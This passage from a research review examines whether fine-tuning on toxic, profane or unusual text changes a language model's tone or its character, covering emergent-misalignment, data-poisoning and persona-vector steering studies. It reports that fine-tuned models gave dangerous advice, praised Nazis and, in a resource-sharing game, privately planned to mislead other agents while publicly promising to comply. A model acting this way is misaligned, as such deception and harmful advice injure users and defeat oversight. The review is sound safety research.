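| Original chat model | 0% | 0% |
| Original, with the thread and the user's past comments in the prompt | 0% | 0% |
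| Trained on counter-arguments | 0.8% | 82.8% |
| Trained on counter-arguments and political Reddit replies | 13.3% | 80.5% |
| Trained on both, with the thread and past comments in the prompt | 8.6% | 90.6% |
| Trained on human interventions, with past comments in the prompt | 5.5% | 35.9% |

Adding the political replies to the training data raised the toxic share of the model's replies from 0.8% to 13.3% (from 1 to 17 of 128). Since these counts are small, Cima and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to 6,912 replies from the whole experiment, which gave an odds ratio of 4.7 for training on political replies. The odds are the number of toxic replies divided by the number of others, so this ratio would raise a toxic rate of 2% to about 9%. Training on the political replies always included the counter-arguments too, so 4.7 is the effect of adding the replies to the counter-arguments,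 not of training on the replies alone.

In the training data, 19.36% of the political comment-reply pairs exceeded the toxicity threshold, compared with 4.95% of the counter-argument pairs and 1.46% of the human interventions. A toxic rate of 13.3% is therefore in the range one would expect from a model that had learned how people on these forums answer each other. The toxicity persisted even under an explicit instruction to be respectful, which is more surprising.

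The main rival explanation is that the models copied toxicity from the prompt, which always contained a toxic comment. Cima and colleagues tested one version of this explanation using conditions in which they had added ten of the user's earlier comments to the prompt. If the model were imitating the user, these comments should have made it more toxic. Among models trained on political replies, the share of toxic outputs was lower with the user's history (7.6%) than without it (9.9%), so the toxicity did not come from the history.

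That test did not measure the effect of the toxic comment itself, which was present either way. The original model was given the same 128 comments and never crossed the threshold, so the comments can't have been sufficient on their own. But fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to respond to toxicity with toxicity. The grammar of the replies provides some evidence for this, since only the models trained on political replies moved closer to the style of the toxic comments. Testing with neutral comments would have helped to show whether the model now uses a hostile tone by default or only when someone else is rude.

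Toxic training data does not explain one result well. Cima and colleagues attribute the toxicity to the political replies alone, as their count of replies scoring above 0.5 suggests, but in their analysis of average toxicity scores, training on human interventions had a larger coefficient than training on political replies (1.03 against 0.57), although hardly any of the interventions were toxic. Some of that increase may be classifier error, if a reply that objects to a slur gets a moderately high score for discussing it. Even so, a model trained on a nearly clean dataset still produced 5.5% toxic replies (last row of the table).

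Fine-tuning mostly removed the original model's long, formulaic appeals for respect rather than adding hostility. Average reply length fell from 72.8 to 16.8 tokens, and the share of replies that appealed to a norm fell from 96% to 20%. Many replies after fine-tuning read like ordinary remarks from another forum member, such as "I think it's more about the color than anything else." Training on counter-arguments did more to remove the moderator's voice than training on political replies, with odds ratios of 7.3 and 2.1. It also produced very few toxic replies, so a model can evidently lose one register without taking up a hostile one.

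The toxic replies also differ from the kind of contempt this report is about. In the example that Cima and colleagues give, the model jokes about killing people so that they won't grow up to vote for Democrats. That reply is objectionable for its content at least as much as for its wording, and a toxicity score does not distinguish between the two.

More than 4,700 crowdworkers rated a selection of the replies and judged most of the fine-tuned versions more human-like but less suitable than the original. They might have noticed the toxicity, but Cima and colleagues had selected replies that were typical of each version, which happened to exclude every reply with a toxicity score above 0.5.

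These results all show near transfer, because the model was trained and tested on answering comments in the same five political forums. Only its role changed, from participant to moderator. There was no comparison model trained on civil replies from those forums. The result is a clear warning about fine-tuning on forum data for a company building a moderation tool, but it provides very little evidence about how the same model would review code or answer a question about a treaty.

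### Hostile claims in neutral prose

One experiment used no real posts, but it shows how training text that is hostile in content but not in tone can affect a model. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied whether descriptions of chatbot users affect how a model treats people. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on synthetic documents and repeated most of the tests on OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model.

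A separate language model wrote the documents in matched sets of four. Each set started from a realistic use of a chatbot, such as a researcher surveying a field, and its four documents shared an outline, genre, cast of names and approximate length. They differed in the motive they gave most users: mainly to help others (prosocial), mainly to exploit others (antisocial), to pursue legitimate goals of their own, or simply to finish the task. Each copy of Qwen trained on 12,358 documents, or about 11 million words.

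The matching here is much closer than in either of the other experiments. The experiment varies content while holding register roughly constant, but a test of hostile register needs the reverse. About 16% of the documents imitate forum or social media threads, and the rest are in genres such as news reports, journal articles and press releases. One antisocial policy brief accuses researchers of using AI-assisted literature reviews to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. The accusation is harsh, but the brief is written like an analyst's report on a trend. The instructions for writing the documents specify the voice of each genre and do not call for insults.

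Kumar and colleagues also made a second antisocial corpus, for which they told the model writing the documents to leave out descriptions of how assistants behave and filtered out any that remained. Documents about people who use an AI assistant to exploit others often describe the assistant going along with it, and a model trained on them might simply imitate that assistant. A model trained on the second corpus still endorsed the antisocial claims almost unanimously and reported little trust in people.

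The change in attitude extended well beyond the documents' subject. The antisocial model gave lower ratings for how good and safe the world is, and for trust in people at large. Given harmless requests, it attributed a negative intention to the user 78% of the time, compared with at most 2% for the other models. It also scored highest on the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Scores on these traits can therefore rise after training on text that isn't written rudely, which matters for the Brain Rot results.

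To see whether the attitude affected decisions, Kumar and colleagues used a trust game. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. The team sometimes gave the model a record of the other player's ten previous exchanges, and sometimes replaced the player's decision with a random device that had the same record. The average amounts sent were:

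| Who decides the return, and their record | Prosocial model | Antisocial model |
|---|---|---|
| A person who returned a fair share | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| An AI-assistant user who returned a fair share | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A person who kept nearly everything | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device that returned a fair share | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A random device that returned almost nothing | $5.4 | $7.19 |

The antisocial model was cautious about sending money only when the recipient was a person, especially one of the users its documents had described. A shift in overall mood would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The result was less clear for OLMo, whose prosocial version also sent more money to the ungenerous device than its antisocial version did.

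The result again depends on the baseline. When Qwen had no record of the other player, the antisocial model sent less than the prosocial one but more than the original model, even though it reported less trust. With OLMo, the antisocial model sent an unfamiliar person $1.1, the original $2.3 and the prosocial one $3.4. The gap between the antisocial and prosocial models is consistent, but whether antisocial training makes a model less trusting than before depends on which model is trained.

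None of these tests measures rude wording, but two other tests are relevant. In one, the models answered people seeking personal advice, and a judge rated how much each reply validated the user, avoided direct suggestions and accepted the user's view of the situation. The antisocial model scored lowest on all three. Its replies were probably cooler and blunter, but not necessarily contemptuous.

The other test was a simulated fishery in which five models share a lake, which stays stocked if each catches 10 tons a month. The team first gave all the models extra training in using tools, because the fine-tuned ones often failed to follow the required format. When one antisocial model joined four copies of the original, it caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, and none of the 15 groups lasted the full year. In every run, the antisocial model's private notes for the first month contained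 a plan to mislead the others.

The model's attitude had changed, but its register had not noticeably changed, and its public messages could be civil. In one run, it planned to exceed its limit by an amount small enough to pass as a mistake. When another model objected, it apologised and wrote, "I promise I'll stick to the 10-ton limit next month." A toxicity classifier would not flag that message.

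Kumar and colleagues checked whether gloomy text in general would have the same effect. They trained models on accounts of good and bad luck for which nobody was to blame. These models did not learn to suspect their users. They portrayed the person seeking advice as manipulative in 4% of their descriptions, compared with 36% for the antisocial model. Training on documents about misbehaving AI systems also gave a different result. That model rarely endorsed the claims about exploitative users, and 5 of the 15 fishing groups it joined lasted the year. The specific claim about people seems to have mattered more than the mood of the text.

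Models learned that claim from a small amount of text. The team replaced most of the antisocial documents with ordinary web pages while keeping the total amount of training the same. With antisocial documents at 1% of the tokens, models endorsed the antisocial view 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web pages alone. Their decisions tracked the share of antisocial text less closely. Models sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 when the share was 1% and $3.51 when it was 100%. For the second antisocial corpus, the amounts were $5.41 and $4.88.

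These documents state the same claim thousands of times in different forms, which makes it easy to learn. Hostile posts rarely assert anything so consistent, and a model can learn their tone as a feature of the forum, so a small share of them in a training set may not be enough to make a model hostile. In the Brain Rot experiment, Llama's psychopathy score was no higher when half the training data was junk tweets than when none of it was.

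Kumar and colleagues finally looked for the cause inside Qwen. All four kinds of training had moved the model's activations away from the Assistant end of the axis that Lu and colleagues mapped, and antisocial training had moved them furthest. To test whether this drift caused the distrust, the team capped the activations so that they could not move past a set point on the axis. The model's endorsement of the antisocial view stayed the same, and the amounts it sent barely changed.

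The team also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes. The difference between the prosocial and antisocial models corresponded to a range of recognisable characters, from caregivers and altruists to saboteurs and spies. But steering along a direction built from these roles and traits changed the amounts sent by at most $0.09. Steering along a direction for negative emotion changed them by at most $0.13 at strengths the team considered comparable to the original gap, though stronger steering had more effect.

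The antisocial model's internals looked more like a saboteur persona, but shifting them back towards a caregiver persona did not make the model noticeably more trusting. The model may have learned a belief about people and acted on it, with the shift in persona as a side effect. However, the interventions covered only certain layers of one model, and Kumar and colleagues do not rule out that a better-targeted intervention would increase trust.

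## Experiments that separate rude wording from harmful content

The reverse of Kumar and colleagues' experiment would make the wording ruder while keeping the facts. The closest anyone has come is a small test by Hunter (2025), a self-funded researcher, described in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Hunter tried to train a model to swear without insulting anyone, but some of its answers were still insulting.

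### Encyclopedia answers with swearing added

Hunter first had a model answer requests of the form "tell me about" followed by the title of a random Wikipedia article. Another model was told to rewrite each answer with frequent swear words without changing any facts or advice. Two models then screened the rewritten answers, with instructions to reject any that contained new speculation, derogatory remarks about people or places, or hostility towards the reader. Hunter kept only the answers that both models approved, which numbered about 2,000.

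Hunter fine-tuned one copy of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on the profane answers and another, as a control, on the original ones. The control set was larger because it included answers whose profane versions had failed the screening, though Hunter doubts that this mattered. Both copies then answered the open-ended prompts that researchers commonly use to test for emergent misalignment. In one, the user writes only "hey I feel bored", and in another, the user offers to grant the model a wish.

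The swearing carried over to these questions, and so did contempt for the user, which the screening should have kept out. The reply to the bored user included a question about what was boring, a crude demand not to be a coward, and an offer to help once the user explained the problem. This is close to leakage as defined earlier, since the prompt was neutral and the reply was usable but contemptuous.

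Some insults may have slipped through the screening. Hunter read 30 of the approved answers and found them satisfactory, but if one approved answer in twenty contained an insult, a sample of that size would miss them all about a fifth of the time. A more interesting possibility is that the model had learned in pretraining that people who swear constantly are often rude to whoever they are talking to, so training on the swearing also made it somewhat ruder.

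Hunter looked for harmful content by having a judge model score the answers and then reading the 75 with the worst scores. Ten were clearly malicious and two were selfish without being malicious. The control model produced no malicious answers. In one harmful answer, the model used its wish to ask for help tracking down a woman who had left, and described her in degrading sexual terms. Many of the other low-scoring answers were harmless, including one that wished for an FBI file about the rock band The Doors and scored 0 out of 100.

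Hunter concluded that all 75 answers suited the kind of person who swears a lot. Even the harmful ones sounded like ordinary unpleasant people, whereas models trained on insecure code can sound like cartoon villains.

The evidence for this is thin. Hunter rated ten of 75 answers as malicious, but those 75 were chosen for their bad scores, and the post does not give the total number of answers, so the overall rate is unknown. Relatives checked ten of Hunter's judgements, and Hunter trained each model only once. The profane model had also become less coherent. Hunter's later draft, *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, reports that when the model was not helpful, it tended towards selfishness rather than serious harm, which is hard to reconcile with the ten malicious answers and two selfish ones in the post.

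Even so, the design meets more of the standard of proof than the experiments with tweets and Reddit replies did, because the prompts were neutral and the two sets of training answers differed mainly in wording. But it lacks a count of insulting answers and a task that calls for a specific register, such as writing a work email. The questions about boredom and wishes instead encourage the model to show a personality.

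### A judge that marks down swearing

In a trial run of 200 answers, Hunter noticed that the judge model gave low scores to profane but harmless answers. One answer to the bored user, an enthusiastic, foul-mouthed description of the Svalbard seed vault, scored 10 out of 100. Hunter switched to another judge and told it to rate the substance of each answer and not to treat profanity as misalignment. The bias shrank but did not disappear. It seemed weakest when swear words were the only difference and more persistent when the whole manner of the answer was gruff.

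The score here is meant to measure content but is partly affected by tone, whereas toxicity classifiers are meant to measure tone but are partly affected by subject matter. An experiment that trains a model on rude text and reports only how often a judge calls its answers misaligned will therefore tend to exaggerate the change in the model's character. Hunter's later draft gives misalignment rates between 12% and 65% for six models, including the profane one. Hunter used much the same procedure to calculate them, so an unknown part of the profane model's rate may be a penalty for swearing.

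Fictional style, like swearing, can mislead judges. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, examined a model trained on fiction and found that many of the answers its judge had marked as misaligned were simply written like fiction, although the users had asked serious questions. They treat this as overfitting and exclude it from emergent misalignment. The finding matters more for the question of register, because a way of writing carried over from stories into serious answers, although the register was not hostile.

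### Harmless answers about excrement and unpopular tastes

If swearing can change a model's behaviour, perhaps any breach of good manners can. Jonathan Bostock tested this in a half-joking 2025 post, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* Bostock fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano on 200 ordinary questions with correct answers that all involved excrement. In one example, the user asks for a test that a doctor might order, and the assistant suggests a stool sample.

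Bostock then asked the model each of the eight standard questions 200 times. It rarely gave harmful answers, but did so more often than the original model. These answers included a wish to hack into government systems and advice to mix household cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas. Owain Evans, a co-author of the first paper on emergent misalignment, replied that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce misaligned answers to these questions 1–2% of the time. He suggested a comparison with ordinary answers to the same prompts.

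Bostock added a control trained on ordinary answers, and it produced fewer harmful answers than the model trained on excrement answers. But training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, started at about 6 for the excrement answers and about 3 for the ordinary ones, and fell to about 1 for both. The excrement answers therefore required a much larger adjustment, which could have made the model more harmful regardless of subject. Another forum member kept the excrement but rewrote the answers in mystical language, in which the farmer and the manure are one consciousness. The loss started even higher, at about 7, yet the model did not become as harmful. This was a single informal run, but it suggests that high initial loss does not fully explain the harm.

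Anders Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used training answers that contained nothing indecent. Models that other researchers had already misaligned tended to prefer unpopular music and art, so Woodruff tested whether training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes would misalign it. The trained model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 15.9% of the time. Training on equally forceful statements of popular tastes had a notably smaller effect. Milder and more fully explained versions of the unpopular tastes still caused misalignment, and the results replicated in Qwen2.5-32B.

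Neither experiment isolates the effect of wording, because a liking for ugly buildings and an answer about manure are both content. But they do show that a model can start giving malicious answers after training on text that contains neither insults nor harmful advice.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that research of this kind needs stronger evidence, repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 1,200 answers from each model and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored its alignment with human values below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. They then rescored the same answers with a different judge and with small changes to the rule:

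| Judge and scoring rule | Trained on unpopular tastes | Trained on excrement answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average of possible scores | 5.88% | 4.52% |
| GPT-4o mini, single score, borderline scores excluded | 3.72% | 3.15% |
| GPT-4o mini, single score, borderline scores included | 9.62% | 6.78% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score, borderline scores excluded | 8.02% | 5.18% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score, borderline scores included | 12.87% | 7.18% |

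The effect also appeared in another model, but the measured rate for unpopular tastes varied more than threefold depending on how the team scored the same text. The averaged rates are about as high as the 4.01% that an earlier team reported after training on deliberately bad code. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers use these rates as a baseline for harmless but unusual data, and compare any effect they attribute to malicious data with that baseline. They did not train a version on ordinary answers, so their figures do not show how much of the effect comes from fine-tuning alone.

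They did not repeat the profanity experiment, and no independent replication of it seems to have appeared.

### Dialect and other stigmatised speech

A dialect is a useful comparison for swearing because both depart from an assistant's usual style, but only swearing suggests hostility. Hunter trained a third copy of Llama on answers in African American Vernacular English, again about random Wikipedia topics. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment* lists this copy among the aligned models, alongside the polite control. If that is correct, a style unusual for an assistant is not enough to make a model malicious. But the draft gives no misalignment rate for the dialect model and does not report whether its training answers were as unexpected to Llama as the profane ones.

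Hunter also planned a version that imitates autistic speech. In *megasilverfist's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, another forum member warned that repeated training runs on the same data can differ considerably. Hunter confirmed that the comparisons used single runs, except for one condition that two groups had trained independently.

Other dialect experiments put the dialect in the user's message. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) paired prompts in African American Vernacular English or a Southern US dialect with toxic or stereotyped answers, and mixed small amounts of this material into the training data. The models became more toxic towards users who wrote in those dialects, most consistently for African American Vernacular English. Answers to users of standard American English were less toxic but still somewhat affected.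 Some answers contained stereotypes but few of the words that toxicity classifiers detect.

In *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?*, half the training examples were harmless and in standard English, and half were misaligned and in African American Vernacular English. The trained model gave considerably more misaligned answers to text in the dialect.

A model can evidently use register as a cue for when to behave badly. This supports the more reassuring view that hostility stays tied to the kind of text it was learned from. The support is limited because the training data in both experiments made the dialect an unusually reliable cue, while real forum data mixes civil and hostile posts in much the same language.

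### Insecure code, which insults nobody

The original work on emergent misalignment used harmful content without rude wording, the reverse of Hunter's arrangement. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant always replied with code containing security flaws. The user had not asked for the flaws and was not warned about them.

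According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model responded to unrelated prompts by praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash.

Harmful answers need not sound rude. OpenAI gives the example of a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, in the same kind of numbered list that the original model used for freelancing and selling valuables.

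Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets, one of secure code and one of the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it and giving a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a security class. Neither control model became broadly misaligned. The assistant's answers were identical in the harmful set and the classroom set, so the broad misalignment must have depended partly on what the request implied about those answers. The equivalent experiment for register would be to train one model on insults the user had asked for, perhaps for a play, and another on the same insults delivered unprompted.

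The harmless purpose offered less protection than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom set and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials, the rate rose to 7.1%, averaged over seven training runs. The model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, the classroom framing seems to have limited the bad behaviour to classroom-like prompts rather than preventing it. A hostile register could likewise appear mainly on prompts that resemble its training data, and a test with only neutral questions would miss it.

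The insecure-code effect is also less reliable than its fame suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied more than a million answers and reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but in only 2 of 12 open models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on the same code, and on average the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work that found the effect only in programming-oriented versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Hunter reports reproducing it in an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B but gives no rates. These results weaken Hunter's comparison between a foul-mouthed character and a cartoonishly evil one, because the evil character may be hard to produce in the model that learned to swear.

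Researchers also disagree about how far the effect reaches. In a discussion of Turner, Soligo and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one commenter argued that the results show how hard it is for misalignment to cross from one domain to another. The reply was that this depends on what "broad" means. For tone, the equivalent question is whether a hostile register carries over only to similar tasks (near transfer) or also to unrelated ones (far transfer).

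Domingues and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons of abuse with other kinds of bad behaviour. They trained eight models on 13 datasets that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment, and scored eight behaviours separately, including abusive and toxic content. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, abuse tended to rise with general misalignment. The misalignment rate on the standard questions accounted for 76% of the variation in abusiveness but only 28% of the variation in deception. However, the test prompts targeted each behaviour, and a refusal counted as a good answer. The abuse score therefore reflects how readily a model produces abusive text when a prompt invites it, not how often it is rude when answering an ordinary request, such as a question about a parcel.

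### Three explanations for the spread

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why such narrow training has such wide effects. The model may infer what kind of speaker would give the training answers and become more like that speaker. It may lose some of the training that made it a polite assistant. Or the unusual data may disrupt it regardless of what the data mean. Which explanation is right makes a large practical difference to a company that trains models on forum posts. If models infer a speaker, the damage depends on the attitude of the posts, but if they lose assistant training or are sensitive to strange text, civil posts could do much of the same damage.

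Hunter's results best fit the inferred-speaker explanation. Besides swearing, the profane model behaved like a recognisable sort of person, and even used insults that the screening was supposed to exclude. Other work is also consistent with this explanation. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), training on outdated bird names changed a model's apparent identity, presumably because old names are evidence about who is writing. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. A bad character may therefore be easier to learn than bad behaviour on one subject.

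A simpler version of this explanation, which Hunter planned to test, is that fine-tuning changed only how often the model swears. Once an answer contained a swear word, the model would continue it as profane text usually continues, with hostility. Hunter noticed that unmodified chat models also gave misaligned answers when told to swear, so the link between swearing and bad behaviour existed before the training. Hunter planned to give the original model the first few words of the profane model's answers, up to the first swear word, and let it finish them. If the completed answers were equally hostile, the extra swearing would explain the hostility without any change in the model's character.

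Models can also learn unwanted habits from training answers that don't suggest malice. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports training models on behaviour that was appropriate in one context and testing them in another where it was wrong. The models carried the behaviour over, and misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. A blunt style that suits a forum could turn up in a condolence letter for the same reason.

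In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) studied the internals of models trained on insecure code and concluded that the training erodes alignment the models already had. This explanation, lost assistant training, fits the finding by Hawkins and colleagues that even polite instructions can make a model more toxic. It is less able to explain why different data produce different kinds of bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues found that models with identical misalignment rates often differed widely in which behaviours had changed. If the models had merely lost their restraint, they should misbehave in much the same way whatever data they were trained on.

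*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports emergent misalignment in "helpful-only" models, which have had no training to refuse harmful requests. This is a further difficulty for explaining emergent misalignment as a loss of safety training, because these models had less of it to lose. But they had still been trained to be helpful assistants, and could have lost some of that training.

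A model that lost all its assistant training would behave like a base model again, so it matters how base models answer the same questions. A commenter on Bostock's post tried several of the questions on DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, formatted as a chat. Most answers were ordinary and helpful, but one of about 30 expressed a wish to kill the president. Recent base models were trained on many chatbot conversations, so they may be able to imitate an assistant before any assistant training.

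Bostock's loss figures are the clearest evidence that unusual data disturbs a model, and Dubiński and colleagues provide more. They trained two models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that explained the errors. The lower the probability a model assigned to the training answers, the more misaligned it later became when a prompt resembled the training context. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a related pattern, in which none of the 29 training schedules tested improved broad alignment without raising the loss on the training data. Learning the narrow data well therefore seemed to conflict with staying aligned.

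The mystical answers were more surprising than the plain excrement answers but did less harm, which suggests that disturbance is not the complete explanation. Hunter's dialect model is further evidence of this, if it was as well behaved as Hunter says.

All three explanations predict less damage from the classroom version of the insecure code, so that result cannot settle whether the model infers a speaker. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model had no need to assume malicious intentions when the implied motive changed. But a request for flawed code also makes the flawed answer less surprising and makes it an act of obedience, which assistant training rewards. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from different data, models and training methods, so researchers cannot yet test one against another.

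Researchers could build a more decisive experiment on Hunter's by rewriting the same encyclopedia answers in courteous but archaic English and in clean but contemptuous English, then adjusting both sets until the model predicted them equally well. If the damage comes only from the data being unusual, both sets should do similar damage. If the model instead infers what kind of speaker would write this way, the archaic answers should produce an old-fashioned, polite assistant, and only the contemptuous ones should make it treat a bored user with contempt.

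## Measurements of hostile tone inside models

The experiments described so far judged models by their answers, which often left it unclear whether training had changed a model's wording or its character. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. For each token, every layer produces thousands of numbers, which together define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some traits correspond to a direction in that space, and text with more of the trait tends to lie further along it. If a model represented register separately from content, it would have a direction that tracks contempt regardless of what a text is about. Researchers have found directions for rudeness, malice, toxicity and sarcasm, but nobody has shown that any of them tracks wording alone.

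### How to extract a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction that tracks a trait in a model's answers. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method for chat models in 2025. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* adapts it to base models to find out when the vectors form. The team used OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public copies from many points in its pretraining, and repeated the work on a second open model, Apertus-8B. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

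Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts describe a character named Alex for the model to write about. For "impolite", the method works as follows:

1. The researchers write two opposing descriptions. One Alex has no patience for pleasantries and thinks that softening a remark insults the listener's intelligence. The other is warm, patient and never dismissive.
2. They add the start of an everyday situation, such as someone asking Alex to explain something basic again, and the model continues the text. There are five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations.
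3. A judge model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only those that show the intended trait and make sense.
4. They average the activations at one layer over each remaining continuation, and then over all the continuations of each kind. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = (average for impolite text) − (average for polite text)

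The subtraction cancels out whatever the two sets share, such as Alex's name, so the vector contains every average difference between them, including any unrelated to rudeness.

To steer the model, the researchers add the vector to the activations *h* at that layer while the model writes:

*h* → *h* + *c* · *μ* · *v*/‖*v*‖

Dividing *v* by its length, ‖*v*‖, leaves only its direction. The typical length of the model's activations at that layer is *μ*, so the coefficient *c* sets how far steering moves an activation, as a fraction of that length. If the typical length were 40 and *c* were 0.25, steering would move each activation 10 units towards rudeness. The team then steered the model on 20 new, neutral situations and measured how much the judge's trait scores rose.

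Their definition of "impolite" is close to a hostile register. It covers rude, dismissive, condescending or brusque behaviour that makes the other person feel unwelcome or foolish. But the impolite Alex is also impatient and proud of his honesty, so the vector probably contains some of his character as well as his tone. The base model also writes about Alex, not as him, so it can describe impolite behaviour in civil prose, for example by saying that he sighs and walks away. This is less of a problem when the team steers chat models, because they answer in their usual format and the rudeness has to appear in the reply itself.

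### Rudeness beside malice

The team could extract usable directions after 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. Copies of the model saved before then could not write well enough for the method to work, so the directions may form sooner. The directions changed considerably as pretraining continued, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Early directions could still steer the finished chat model, though later ones tended to work better.

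A model therefore has some internal representation of rudeness before anyone fine-tunes it on forum posts. Training on insults would only need to make the model more likely to express contempt, not teach it what contempt is.

OLMo-3's post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the effect of steering on impoliteness but not on the other traits. The team attributes this to the polite example answers, which directly contradict an impolite style. Steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened only with preference training, and reinforcement learning changed little.

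This is some of the better evidence that rudeness and malice can change separately, since courteous examples weakened rudeness but not malice. However, steering towards evil had more effect after supervised fine-tuning than before it. The team suspects that the trait had merely become easier to extract, which could have hidden a real decline in malice.

The same experiments also suggest that the two traits are linked. When the team plotted the vectors from successive copies of OLMo-3 on a two-dimensional map, "evil" and "impolite" followed parallel paths, which the team takes as a sign that the representations may be intertwined. The map is weak evidence by itself because it compresses thousands of dimensions into two, and two vectors can drift in the same way without pointing in similar directions. But "sycophantic" stayed close to where it began, so the drift was not common to all traits.

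Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits in two chat models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both models were patient and respectful by default, but steering could make them impolite. In Qwen, impoliteness showed the second-largest gain of any trait. "Evil" was harder to study in gpt-oss because the model refused to write malicious examples when the prompt described it as evil, so the researchers had no examples to average into a vector. They then took an "evil" vector from a version that another developer had fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original model, which raised the original's evil score to as much as 62 out of 100.

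The original model therefore had the capacity for malice, and the method had failed because the model did not comply. Its post-training seems to suppress malice much more strongly than rudeness. This would be a reasonable priority for a developer, since a rude answer does less harm than a malicious one, but it also means that rudeness may return more easily.

### One trait in three kinds of text

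If a hostile trait learned in one kind of text had its own separate direction there, training on quarrels might leave stories and reports untouched. *Tracing Persona Vectors* includes a test of this for "evil". Besides descriptions of Alex, the team used short dialogues in which he speaks next, and stories for the model to continue. They extracted a direction from each format and used it to steer all three. The average increases in the evil score, from unsteered scores between 1 and 2 out of 100, were:

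| Source of the direction | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three combined | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

Every direction worked to some extent on every format, though the dialogue direction's effect on stories was not statistically significant. The story direction affected dialogues more than the dialogue direction did. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations between 18 and 35 points, so steering probably left many answers almost unchanged and made a few very malicious.

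Any two of the directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and each brought out a somewhat different kind of evil. For example, OLMo-3 showed much less sadism when the team steered it with the dialogue direction. Two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine close to 0, so a value a little under 0.5 still indicates a substantial shared component. At that value, pushing the activations 10 units along one direction also moves them nearly 5 units along the other, which may be enough to explain why each direction worked outside its own format.

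The format mattered more in Apertus. For each kind of text, the direction taken from that kind worked best, and the dialogue direction again had its weakest effect on stories. Dialogue is the format most like a forum quarrel, so this result is mildly reassuring about transfer to distant tasks.

The team ran this test for "evil" but not for "impolite", because "evil" was the easiest trait to steer and writing the extra prompts took a lot of work. Rudeness could well depend more on format than malice does. A malicious character can pursue the same aim in any kind of text, but a remark that is rude in a letter may be normal in a chat. All three formats also show a person in everyday situations, unlike a maths problem or an encyclopedia article.

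### OpenAI's toxic and sarcastic features

Researchers have to choose a trait before they can extract a persona vector. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead started with versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice or insecure code, and looked for what had changed inside them.

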